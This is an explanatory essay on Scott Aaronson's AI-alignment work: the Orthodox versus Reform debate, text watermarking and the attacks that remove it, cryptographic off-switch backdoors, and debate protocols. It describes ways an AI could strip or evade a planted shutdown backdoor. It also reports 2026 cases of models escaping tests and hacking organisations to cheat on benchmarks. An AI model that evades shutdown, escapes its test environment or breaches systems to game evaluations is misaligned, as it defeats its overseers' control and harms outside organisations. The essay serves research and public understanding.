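# Theoretical computer science in AI alignment: Scott Aaronson's work at OpenAI and after

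## Why a complexity theorist went to OpenAI, and what he meant by "reform" alignment (2022–2023)

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can compute, verify, learn or hide, and with what resources. In June 2022 Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin known mostly for his work on quantum computing, took leave to join OpenAI, the company behind the language model GPT-3. He wanted to find out whether theoretical computer science had anything to offer alignment. He planned to stay one year but stayed two.

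Complexity theorists judge a method by how fast its number of steps grows with the size of the input. They call it efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows as some fixed power of the input size. Suppose a university must fit 100 exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. The obvious method is to try every timetable, but there are 3^100 of them, roughly a 5 followed by 47 zeros. A clerk can check a finished timetable much faster, by going down the list of students. Theorists call a valid timetable an NP witness, a short piece of evidence that lets an efficient checker confirm that three slots are enough. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have such witnesses, and P is the class of problems that efficient methods can solve. Most theorists conjecture that P ≠ NP. If so, no polynomial-time method solves every timetabling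 problem of this kind, even though a proposed timetable can be checked efficiently.

A person supervising a more capable AI is in something like the clerk's position, which is why the gap between finding and checking interests people in alignment. The analogy is imperfect because nobody has defined "an AI doing what people want" as exactly as the clerk can define a good timetable. In *OpenAI!*, the blog post that announced his move, Aaronson told a reader who asked about the computational complexity of alignment that most of the difficulty lay in defining the term, and that an answer, if one exists, would take "a subfield of CS".

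### The recruitment

Aaronson's move to OpenAI began in the comment section of his blog, where two readers, Max Ra and Matt Putz, asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. Treating the question as hypothetical, he replied that money was not the main thing. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that someone could potentially answer and on which he had an unusual angle, since he had an "absolutely terrible track record" of working on things because he felt he should. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

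Complexity theory had reached AI safety before Aaronson did. He credited Paul Christiano, his former student, with bringing its intuitions to the field. Christiano was an undergraduate at MIT when his project for Aaronson's course turned into a joint paper on quantum money, and he did a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley before leaving for AI safety. He led alignment research at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory nonprofit, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Aaronson found the safety researchers he met that June keener on complexity theory than he was. They wanted to know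 whether the famous theorems about weak verifiers and powerful provers could help people check a powerful AI, and his short answer was "maybe, on some level!"

Some people sneered that Aaronson had waited until the subject was respectable, and he largely agreed. He could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, so he thought the time to join a fringe topic was when one could see its path into the mainstream. He admitted that this reasoning might be self-serving. Others suspected that OpenAI wanted his name more than his ideas. He said he could not prove them wrong and that people would have to judge the work itself.

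He arrived with three candidate projects. One was a theory of learning in dangerous environments, "where making the wrong query might kill you". Classical learning theory counts how many examples a learner needs and assumes it can keep learning after a wrong guess, so it is of little use for a learner that a single mistake could kill. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in the comments that a learner can approximate the best long-run behaviour in polynomial time in safe environments, but that in dangerous ones even the approximation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. She had considered starting the learner from a policy already known to be safe and letting it gradually widen the set of safe actions, but such a learner would never take a long-term risk.

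Another project was to work out what would count as an explanation of a neural network's output, and how hard it is to compute one. The remaining idea was to study how weaker agents can verify stronger ones. If P ≠ NP, the gap between solving a problem and recognising a solution can be exponential. Aaronson noticed that the gap in machine learning is real but much smaller. Telling cat pictures from other pictures is easier than generating them, but not exponentially easier, and engineers can use the generator to improve the discriminator. He wanted to know whether theory had a model of this, and how far interactive protocols or debates between AIs could widen the gap. The project that got furthest in his first year was a separate one, watermarking, which hides a detectable statistical signal in a model's text.

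### Experiments or a theory

Aaronson had known the AI-risk community since about 2006, when he and Eliezer Yudkowsky were reading each other's blogs. Yudkowsky, the leading figure at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued for years that a superintelligent AI was likely to destroy humanity. Aaronson neither endorsed nor dismissed this view, but he could not see what anyone wanted him to do if he agreed. He generalized this point in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022, arguing that to make progress, a science needs experiments or observations, or failing that, a rigorous mathematical theory. Without either, he argued, researchers get no signal when they go wrong, and they tend to treat as important whatever influential people say is important.

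He spelled out the rule in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Theory and experiment, he said, are each "something external to yourself that can tell you when you were wrong". For decades quantum computing had theory but hardly any machines to test it on, while deep learning had plenty of data but almost no theory of why it works. Alignment had neither, and he compared it to string theory. Filan objected that parts of string theory are good mathematics. Aaronson agreed, and said that a field in this position should break off the pieces for which it does have a theory or data, which is roughly what he then tried to do at OpenAI.

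By 2022, the arrival of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 had changed the situation. Neither could destroy the world, but people could test safeguards on them. This is a slightly odd argument for hiring a theorist, since GPT-3 made experiments possible but did not supply a mathematical theory. Aaronson thought Christiano and others had laid foundations for such a theory, but he put it at about the stage of the Web in 1992, and in the interview he said flatly that it did not yet exist. Yudkowsky had meanwhile concluded that humanity was almost certainly doomed, so he and Aaronson had roughly swapped places on whether alignment research was worth doing.

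Mikhail Samin objected to this part of the argument in a post, writing that nobody gets to experiment on superhuman agents more than once, so experiments on today's models cannot replace a rigorous theory of what such agents are like and which would be safe. The post called for dozens of research programmes to look for that theory. Samin retracted it after Aaronson replied by email, but the worry is common. Filan raised a version of it, that the frightening problems appear in systems smart enough to anticipate their overseers and deceive them.

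Aaronson replied that deception would develop gradually, like every other ability. AIs that deceive badly, or that fool one person and not another, would appear before an AI that plots one perfect move. He gave the example of a request that GPT write a sorting program that secretly treats the number five differently. The model produced code with a condition named "not five", which he thought was about the level of a preschooler. If the change came all at once instead, he would "tend to agree" with Yudkowsky that the situation was hopeless. He and his critics therefore agree on quite a lot, but they disagree about whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, only earlier. He also suggested that if no continuous line runs from GPT to a truly dangerous AI, there may be less to worry about. This step seems weak, because someone who expects a sudden jump would consider the lack of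 a continuous line the worst case.

### Orthodox and Reform

Aaronson half-jokingly named his position in a November 2022 blog post, *Reform AI Alignment*. People kept calling alignment an end-times religion, and he replied that, if so, it had grown large enough to have a Reform branch beside the Orthodox one of Yudkowsky and MIRI. He listed eight differences between the two. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then also at OpenAI and leaned Orthodox, replied to all eight in the comments, judging four of them lopsided but basically right and four unfair.

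Two of the eight points concern where the danger lies. On Aaronson's account, the Orthodox worry almost entirely about an AI that has goals of its own and deceives people, and they think the outcome depends on a few engineers. Reform worries at least as much about bad people using AI as a weapon, and sees AI risk as connected to everything else (a war over Taiwan could decide who gets the chips). Kokotajlo accepted the description and defended the Orthodox side. He guessed that AI would become a world-ending weapon in human hands perhaps a year before it became dangerous by itself, with something like a 5% chance that people would destroy the world in that year and a much higher risk from unaligned AI afterwards. Aaronson guessed that the same gap would last decades. Much of the rest follows from the length of that gap, because work on misuse is the urgent part of the problem if there are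 decades to spare but close to a distraction if there is only a year.

They also disagreed about how quickly AI would become dangerous and how much intelligence could achieve on its own. Aaronson attributed to the Orthodox a fear of "FOOM", in which an AI goes from seeming harmless to being murderous within hours or days. He expected a slow trainwreck that people would see coming but be unable to coordinate to stop. Kokotajlo called this a caricature, saying that even Yudkowsky had often mentioned figures like six months. Kokotajlo's own range was a few months to a few years. Aaronson proposed counting anything under a year as FOOM and anything over a decade as its opposite, and said he firmly favored the slow view. He also thought that a hostile AI would struggle to get power, factories and human allies. Kokotajlo thought a smart one would get them fairly easily by playing dumb, persuading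 people and hacking. Kosoy added that charisma is also a form of intelligence, and that Aaronson's joke about the limits of brains in high school therefore missed the point.

Reform alignment applies the same experiments-or-theory rule to learning about the problem, so it favours studying existing systems and bringing mainstream science on board. Kokotajlo said the Orthodox would love to have mainstream science if it moved faster, and asked how DALL-E's failures could teach anyone to align an agent that might be lying. Aaronson answered that a little reinforcement learning had suppressed misbehaviour surprisingly well, and that researchers could look inside a model trained to lie and find something like its "true beliefs". These findings are real, but they come from models that had no reason to hide anything, so they are an answer to Kokotajlo only if the gradual picture is right.

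The last pair is about who gets to act. Aaronson thought winning broad public support was close to a moral duty. He also feared that a "pivotal act", a drastic step by one group to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Kokotajlo preferred to persuade the experts and let the public follow. The two disagreed less about pivotal acts than the post suggested, since Kokotajlo said the Orthodox shared Aaronson's fear and that the term had done more harm than good.

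Some readers disliked the labels more than the content. They complained that "Orthodox" and "Reform" sort people into tribes, and that "Reform" implies the other group is broken. One commenter under Aaronson's post argued that the eight contrasts split the real clusters of opinion instead of separating them. Another supported this by scoring himself as Reform on five, Orthodox on two and neither on one. That criticism seems right. A person can expect a slow takeoff and still distrust public campaigns, so the list works better as eight separate questions than as a choice between two camps.

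In the comments, Aaronson put the chance of human extinction within a century, from all causes, at one in six or more, and expected AI to play some part because it would play a part in everything. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), he gave about a 2% chance to the narrower claim that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in extinction, and a similar or higher chance to its playing a central role in saving humanity. He also rejected the practical form of the Orthogonality Thesis, the Orthodox premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He argued that education has improved people's goals along with their abilities. But this evidence all comes from humans, who start out with much the same drives, and he granted that a brilliant paperclip-maximiser was possible.

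Boaz Barak, another theoretical computer scientist, who later joined OpenAI himself, had independently reached similar views with Ben Edelman, and they published an essay at almost the same time. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* distinguished AIs with short-term goals, such as writing a program that meets a specification, from AIs that plan over years. Barak and Edelman argued that people would lose control only if powerful AIs with long-term goals could beat humans assisted by powerful short-term AIs. They doubted this would happen, because the world is chaotic and extra intelligence helps less as the planning horizon lengthens. Training is also harder over long horizons, because if every step might lead to a dead end, the chance of ever reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. They also drew on a long-standing idea in theoretical computer science,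 that verifying a solution is easier than finding one, to suggest that even a very complex system could explain itself to a simple checker.

### The escapes of 2026

In the Filan interview, Aaronson had said he would be more scared if an AI deceived people for its own ends, spread copies of itself online and hid the evidence. Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, and a week later Anthropic said that its own had hacked three organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute described deceptive and harmful behaviour by both companies' models in its tests (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI and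 Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*).

In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, a post from that August, Aaronson conceded that this was "exactly the sort of thing that the rationalists were ridiculed for predicting". He added that the models had so far "merely" done it to cheat on benchmarks people had given them, not for strange goals of their own. No malicious person directed these break-ins, which counts against the old list's expectation that misuse would come decades before trouble from the AIs themselves. But the trouble came gradually, and people caught it while it was still small, much as he had told Filan it would.

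The episode also counts against the hope that short-term goals keep an AI safe. Passing a benchmark is a very short-term goal, yet models pursuing it left their test environment and got into other people's servers. Barak and Edelman had acknowledged that short-term systems carry their own risks, and had expected AI to surpass people at hacking. They preferred to prevent break-ins by having people use AI tools to build formally verified systems that neither humans nor machines could break into.

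## Watermarking and the cryptographic off-switch: the OpenAI projects and their fate (2022–2026)

In his first months at OpenAI, Aaronson looked for projects that met three criteria: OpenAI could deploy the result in GPT or another current system, the result would address a real safety worry, and theoretical computer science could contribute to it. He had been afraid that no project would meet all three.

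Trolls on his blog led Aaronson to the idea of watermarking GPT's text. In the summer of 2022 they were impersonating other people there, quite convincingly, and he realised that GPT would make this far easier. He told Filan that the same was true of personalised spam, mass propaganda and term papers. Nearly every misuse he could think of depended on hiding that GPT had written the text, so a way to recognise GPT's text would make all of them harder.

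Aaronson worked on a watermark that only someone with a secret key can detect, because the simpler options had problems. OpenAI could log everything GPT writes and look up suspect text. But people edit what they copy, so the lookup would have to match fragments, and a clever user could exploit it to learn what other people had been asking for. OpenAI could also train a classifier to tell AI text from human text, but the classifiers of the time flagged parts of the Bible as AI-written, and telling the two apart gets harder as models get better at writing like people.

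### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the neural network gives every candidate token i a probability p_i, and the server draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's watermarking scheme changed only how the server makes this draw.

In Aaronson's scheme, the server holds a secret key for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. For each candidate next token i, the server applies the function to the four preceding tokens and the candidate to get a number r_i between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the model's probability for token i.

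If two tokens each have probability 50%, both exponents are 2 and the token with the larger r is chosen. If one token has probability 99% and the other 1%, the exponents are about 1.01 and 100. Even if the rare token's r is 0.99, raising it to the 100th power gives about 0.37, so the common token is still chosen unless its own r is below about 0.37.

Each token comes up exactly as often as it would without the watermark. If token i has drawn the value r, it beats another token j when r_j is below r^(p_j/p_i). Since r_j is uniformly random between 0 and 1, the chance of that is r^(p_j/p_i). The chance that token i beats every other token is the product of these chances. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_i, so the product is r^((1−p_i)/p_i), or r^(1/p_i − 1). Integrating over r from 0 to 1 gives p_i. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026)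 uses the same step to derive the exact distribution of the winning r. People were surprised when Aaronson explained that the watermark doesn't change how often each token comes up, because they expected it to reduce quality somewhat.

The proof assumes fresh random numbers at every step. But when the same four tokens come up again, the function returns the same numbers, and if the probabilities are also the same, the scheme picks the same next token.

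The detector has only the finished text. It cannot recompute the probabilities without the prompt, but it can use the key to recompute each token's r, and it adds up ln(1/(1 − r)) over the text. In unmarked text, the r's are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each term has mean 1 and variance 1. The total over M tokens follows a gamma distribution with mean and variance M, as *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) sets out. In marked text, the r's of the chosen tokens are skewed toward 1, where the logarithm is large, so the total is higher.

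How much higher depends on how predictable each token is. If two tokens are equally likely at every step, the winning r is the larger of two random numbers, and the term averages 1.5. A marked text of 100 tokens then scores about 150, while unmarked text scores 100 give or take 10. Ordinary text almost never reaches that gap of five standard deviations by chance. If one token has a 99% probability at every step, the average is only about 1.05, so a marked text of 100 tokens scores about 105, too close to 100 to reveal the watermark. The gap grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the noise grows only with its square root, so reaching the same confidence takes roughly 10,000 tokens.

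Aaronson's theorem states this in terms of entropy, the usual measure of how uncertain the next token is. If the average entropy per token is δ (in natural-log units), marked text scores on average at least 1 + (π²/6 − 1)δ per token, a bound that *TextSeal* (2026) restates with a proof. The number of tokens the detector needs therefore grows in proportion to log(1/α)/δ², where α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the text required, while lowering the chance of error takes relatively little extra text. A list of the first 200 primes has almost no entropy, so it can hardly carry a mark.

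Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype and found that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. This suggests that everyday GPT prose was much closer to the coin-flip case than to the 99% case. The watermark had passed the three tests, at least in the view of OpenAI's engineers.

### What removes it

Light editing does not remove the mark. Each change spoils only the five-token runs that contain it, and the detector still adds up the rest. With shorter runs, the mark would survive heavier editing but be easier to notice, since using runs of one token amounts to favouring a fixed list of words. Aaronson chose five as a compromise.

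Aaronson had no defence against a student who asks for the essay in French and puts it through Google Translate, or who has a weaker model paraphrase it. In the "emoji attack", the user asks for an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, which breaks up every run.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, fixed a different weakness, the repeated random numbers. As they understood Aaronson's scheme, nobody can tell marked text from ordinary text as long as no two outputs share a long enough string of tokens. But a user who chooses the prompts can easily force such repeats. Their scheme leaves the text unmarked until it contains enough randomness, then uses that text as the seed for the rest, so a seed almost never recurs. They proved that without the key, no efficient test can tell the marked model from the original, whatever the prompts.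 The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. They also proved, under some further assumptions, that no undetectable watermark can be completely unremovable.

Zhang, Edelman, Barak and colleagues took this much further in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the text clearly worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt and can make small random changes to it. The proof assumes that these changes have a fair chance of preserving quality and that, repeated often enough, they can lead from one good answer to most of the others.

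The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the text is no worse, and repeats. Marked texts have to be a small fraction of all the good answers, because otherwise the detector would flag text that people wrote themselves. After enough changes, the text is therefore almost certainly unmarked. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three published watermarks, using a small open model to replace short spans of text. The average detection scores fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above unmarked text to below 1.7. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4 rated the originals less than 0.1 better than the altered texts.

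Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption about judging quality by appealing to the rule that checking is easier than producing. This rule helps the attacker here, though elsewhere in alignment it gives hope to the people overseeing an AI. The assumption about small changes seems less secure. Zhang and colleagues point out that a prompt with only one good answer leaves no room for a watermark, but a prompt could also have many good answers that can't be reached from one another by small edits.

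In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from late 2025, Aaronson asked whether a watermark could be placed in a text's ideas instead of its words, so that it would survive translation. The theorem allows for this but rules out a watermark that survives every attack, because the random walk can change the ideas too. A student who cheats can submit any essay that would get the same grade, not just a reworded version of the original. Weaker watermarks are still useful for purposes such as catching plain copying or keeping AI text out of training data.

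### Why OpenAI kept it back

OpenAI never deployed the scheme. According to Aaronson, one reason was that customers might hate the idea of a watermark and leave for a competitor. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* published an account based on internal documents. *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that the tool had by then been ready for about a year, and that nearly a third of ChatGPT users had told OpenAI a detector would put them off. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, however, people favoured a detection tool by four to one, according to the *Journal* report as quoted by Willison (2024). In the summer of 2023 OpenAI joined other companies in a voluntary commitment to the White House to develop ways of marking AI content, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

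An OpenAI spokesperson called the method "technically promising" but said it had important risks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* describes one of them, a worry among staff that detection would stigmatise people who are still learning English and use ChatGPT to write it. The staff were worried about people whom a watermark would identify correctly, and it should rarely flag anyone wrongly. Classifiers have a related but different problem, because they wrongly flag non-native writers more often than others.

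Google DeepMind went ahead with a similar scheme, SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, describes how it works. It too leaves the network unchanged and alters only how the server picks tokens. In the basic version, the server draws a batch of candidate tokens from the model's distribution and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher pseudorandom score wins each match, and the winners are paired again with new scores until one token is left. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. The server skips the watermark whenever the last few tokens repeat a sequence from earlier in the response.

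They tested it on nearly 20 million live responses from Google's chatbot Gemini, about half of them watermarked. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In separate tests on smaller models, the tournament watermark was easier to detect than Aaronson's when the model had little choice between tokens, and about as easy when it had a lot. The tournament slowed generation by 0.57%, compared with 0.26% for Aaronson's rule. Google then turned the watermark on for Gemini.

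These figures settle the question of quality about as well as anyone could ask, but the ratings didn't measure whether users would stay with a chatbot that could give them away, which was OpenAI's commercial question. Most Gemini users haven't had to face that possibility either, because people have to apply to use Google's detector. Aaronson complained that Google has been stingy with access, and his colleagues still ask him how to catch cheating students. There is a technical reason for caution, though, which he had explained to Filan. A cheat who can run the detector freely can keep editing until it no longer goes off, and someone with the key can also forge the mark and pass off invented text as the chatbot's.

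Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way from August 2026, as far as that is technically feasible. It does not prescribe a statistical watermark like Aaronson's. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that such a watermark cannot cover everything, because companies have to cooperate and people who run open models themselves can leave it out. Aaronson's scheme has done better among researchers than it did at OpenAI. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) describes it as the first watermark that leaves the token probabilities unchanged and as a baseline in many studies, and new papers were still building on it in September 2026.

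### The cryptographic off-switch

Aaronson's other main idea, the cryptographic off-switch, started from a result that seemed bad for safety. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it, a secret trigger that changes the output. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. For a fee, the company could then tell applicants how to change the requested amount slightly to guarantee approval, and no test the bank could feasibly run would reveal the backdoor.

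"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) describes a way to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model, and if part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the checker determines the output. If one-way functions exist, nobody without the key can efficiently find any input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the checker.

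Hiding a backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data is much harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved it possible only for certain networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. For one type of network, detecting the tampering would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. For another, it would mean solving the planted clique problem, which is to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

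Aaronson proposed using the same technique for safety. People training a powerful AI would plant a backdoor in it, so that a secret input makes it shut down or enter a safe mode. The standard objection to an off-switch is that a clever AI will find it and disable it. Here, even an AI that suspected the switch was there and could rewrite its own weights would have to solve a cryptographically hard problem to find it. The proposal goes far beyond the theorem, which is about flipping the answer of a shallow classifier. Aaronson acknowledged in 2022 that nobody knew whether such backdoors could exist in deep networks.

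Another problem is that an AI might filter out strange inputs. Filan suggested using the watermark as the trigger, so that the AI would shut down on reading a text with an unusually high watermark score. Without the key, the AI could not write a filter for such texts. Aaronson replied that it might instead find the part of its own network that computes the score and remove it, so the designers would have to disguise that part. He also did not know how to put the watermark inside a model's weights.

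By 2025 Aaronson had become more doubtful about the foundations of the off-switch. He said that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had found technical issues in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, and that more work was needed. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) explain one problem, which they credit to Christ and Gunn. The 2022 paper did not analyse how well an attacker could do without the key, and for the lattice-based backdoor, an efficient attacker can do better than the key holder. The backdoor may be perfectly hidden, but it gives the key holder no special power, so outsiders could also trigger an off-switch built on it.

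Bogdanov and colleagues have a construction without this flaw for some deep networks. The first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The key lets its owner turn any input into a different one that produces almost the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell the altered network from an unaltered one. This answers part of the question Aaronson left open, although making a network confuse two inputs is different from making it obey a command. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a use closer to watermarking, in which a trainer could reveal the key to prove who made the model.

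For Aaronson, the deeper difficulty is that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Backdoors in ML*, Alam and Saalmann's (2026) notes on Vafa's lectures at MIT, compares this to washing your hands, which works even if you don't know whether there are germs on them. One method is to run the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and take the majority answer. The noise disrupts a trigger that depends on a small, precise change. Another method is to never ask the model the real question directly. To check x + y on an unreliable calculator, for example, one can pick a random r, compute (x + r) + (y − r), and repeat. This second method has been proven to work for highly structured functions, such as polynomials, but it is not known whether anything similar works for natural language. Theorists developed these methods to protect users from dishonest trainers,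 but an AI could use them to remove an off-switch that its trainers had planted in good faith.

An AI might not need such subtle means to evade the off-switch. It could wrap itself in a few lines of code that replace any shutdown command with something else, or train a successor that has no backdoor. In 2023 Aaronson took some comfort from the fact that an AI training a successor would face its own alignment problem, because it would have to make sure that the successor shared its goals. In the 2025 talk he gave both examples without that reassurance. He asked instead for a definition of an "unremovable" backdoor, which is needed before anyone can prove a theorem about the off-switch. An AI could get rid of such a backdoor only by giving up abilities it wants to keep.

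### The end of the leave

Aaronson also gave the name "Minesweeper learning" to his older question about learning when a wrong query can kill you. In the computer game, the player has to learn where the mines are by clicking on squares that may contain one. Playing optimally is NP-hard, but as far as he knew, nobody had proved any useful bound on how often an optimal player wins. He was not sure that an answer would help AI safety.

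Aaronson belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on aligning AI more capable than people. Its leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had recruited him. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI split up the team and merged it into others. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson wrote that Leike's departure had come as a shock. He also said that in two years he had never met anyone at the company who laughed at talk of safety, though he thought outsiders were right to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives. His leave was already due to end that summer, and he planned to spend the remaining months pushing for the watermark's release. Interest in it had just picked up again inside the company and among legislators. The tool was still unreleased when the *Wall Street Journal* published its story that August.

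## What a weak checker can establish about a strong AI: interactive proofs and ARC's conjecture (2018–2026)

The theorems that most excited OpenAI's alignment team when it recruited Aaronson date from the early 1990s. They concern interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying.

Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether she swapped them. A friend who can see the colours always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and passes each test with probability 1/2. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576, so if the friend passes 20 tests, she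 can be almost certain that the balls differ, although she still can't see the difference.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that a polynomial-time verifier questioning a prover can settle exactly the questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of those questions. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. One PSPACE question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A winning strategy needs an answer to every possible reply, so it is usually far too long to write down and check.

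The proof turns the question into a claim about the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of points. The prover must defend this claim through a series of smaller ones, each about a polynomial in one variable. Each time, the verifier picks a random point, and the prover must defend the polynomial's value there. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who starts with a false claim almost always has to keep making false claims, including the last one, which is simple enough for the verifier to check by calculation.

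OpenAI's team also asked about two related theorems. MIP = NEXP shows that a verifier can settle even harder problems by questioning two provers who cannot talk to each other. The PCP theorem shows that a verifier can check a suitably written proof by reading only a few of its bits.

### Two provers who disagree

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AIs on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the AI that wins. Aaronson compared it to listening to physicists talk about Euclidean wormholes, where he can't tell whether one physicist is right but does a little better when several argue. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE.

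*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge also doesn't have to read much of the debate. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts all the results or points to one step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. The judge checks only that step. If the computation is a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify Bob's gate and 3 more for its two inputs and output. For every problem that efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

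All of this assumes that Bob can find the bad step. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem: a dishonest debater can easily produce a long argument containing a mistake that an equally capable opponent can't find. Bob may be sure that the argument is wrong but unable to show where.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, dealt with part of the problem. Their honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially more. But according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the protocol works for a more limited class of problems. The 2025 protocol covers a broader class because Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, and Alice has to show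 that his estimates are off. If Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, she can't tell which estimate to attack. The protocol works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't flip when the estimates change a little, and it guarantees honesty only on average over many questions.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed the words "on average". Li and Xun are both at Aaronson's university. Suppose Alice argues that most papers in a field support a statistical assumption, and lists two-thirds of them as supportive. If at most half actually do, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of her list, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie by checking one listed paper at random. But if she lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single misdescribed paper could change the result, and Bob might have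 to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number ρ, which is 4 when Alice says two-thirds. If the smaller claims are themselves broken down, through d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each run of the debate. If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones at each of five levels, checking everything would mean looking at about 9.5 billion claims. With ρ = 4, Bob's chance is at least 1 in 1,024 per run, so over 5,000 runs he catches a lie more than 99% of the time. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does. In the 2025 protocol, by contrast, the strategy that beats a dishonest Alice depends on how she cheats, which makes it harder to train for.

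The ban on sensitive arguments is reasonable for evidence that accumulates, like the papers, but less helpful for a chain of reasoning in which every step must hold. A chain of 100 steps has a ρ of 100, and Bob can do no better than pick a step at random.

Experimental work is less advanced than the theory. Li and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 that found some evidence that debate helps certain weaker language models judge other models' answers. They also mention a 2025 training method for mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

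### What is there to verify?

In weekly calls while Aaronson was at OpenAI, Sutskever would encourage his projects and then ask for "the mathematical definition of goodness". Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it. His main objection to using interactive proofs for alignment is that this definition is still missing. The proof of IP = PSPACE starts from a claim written as a formula that can be turned into a polynomial, and nobody has such a formula for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want".

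Debate theorists reply that human judgment can replace the formula. Li and colleagues, like the earlier theorists, model that judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. The debate reduces a question too big for a person to one small enough for the person to answer. Nobody then has to define niceness, as long as people can recognise a small enough piece of it.

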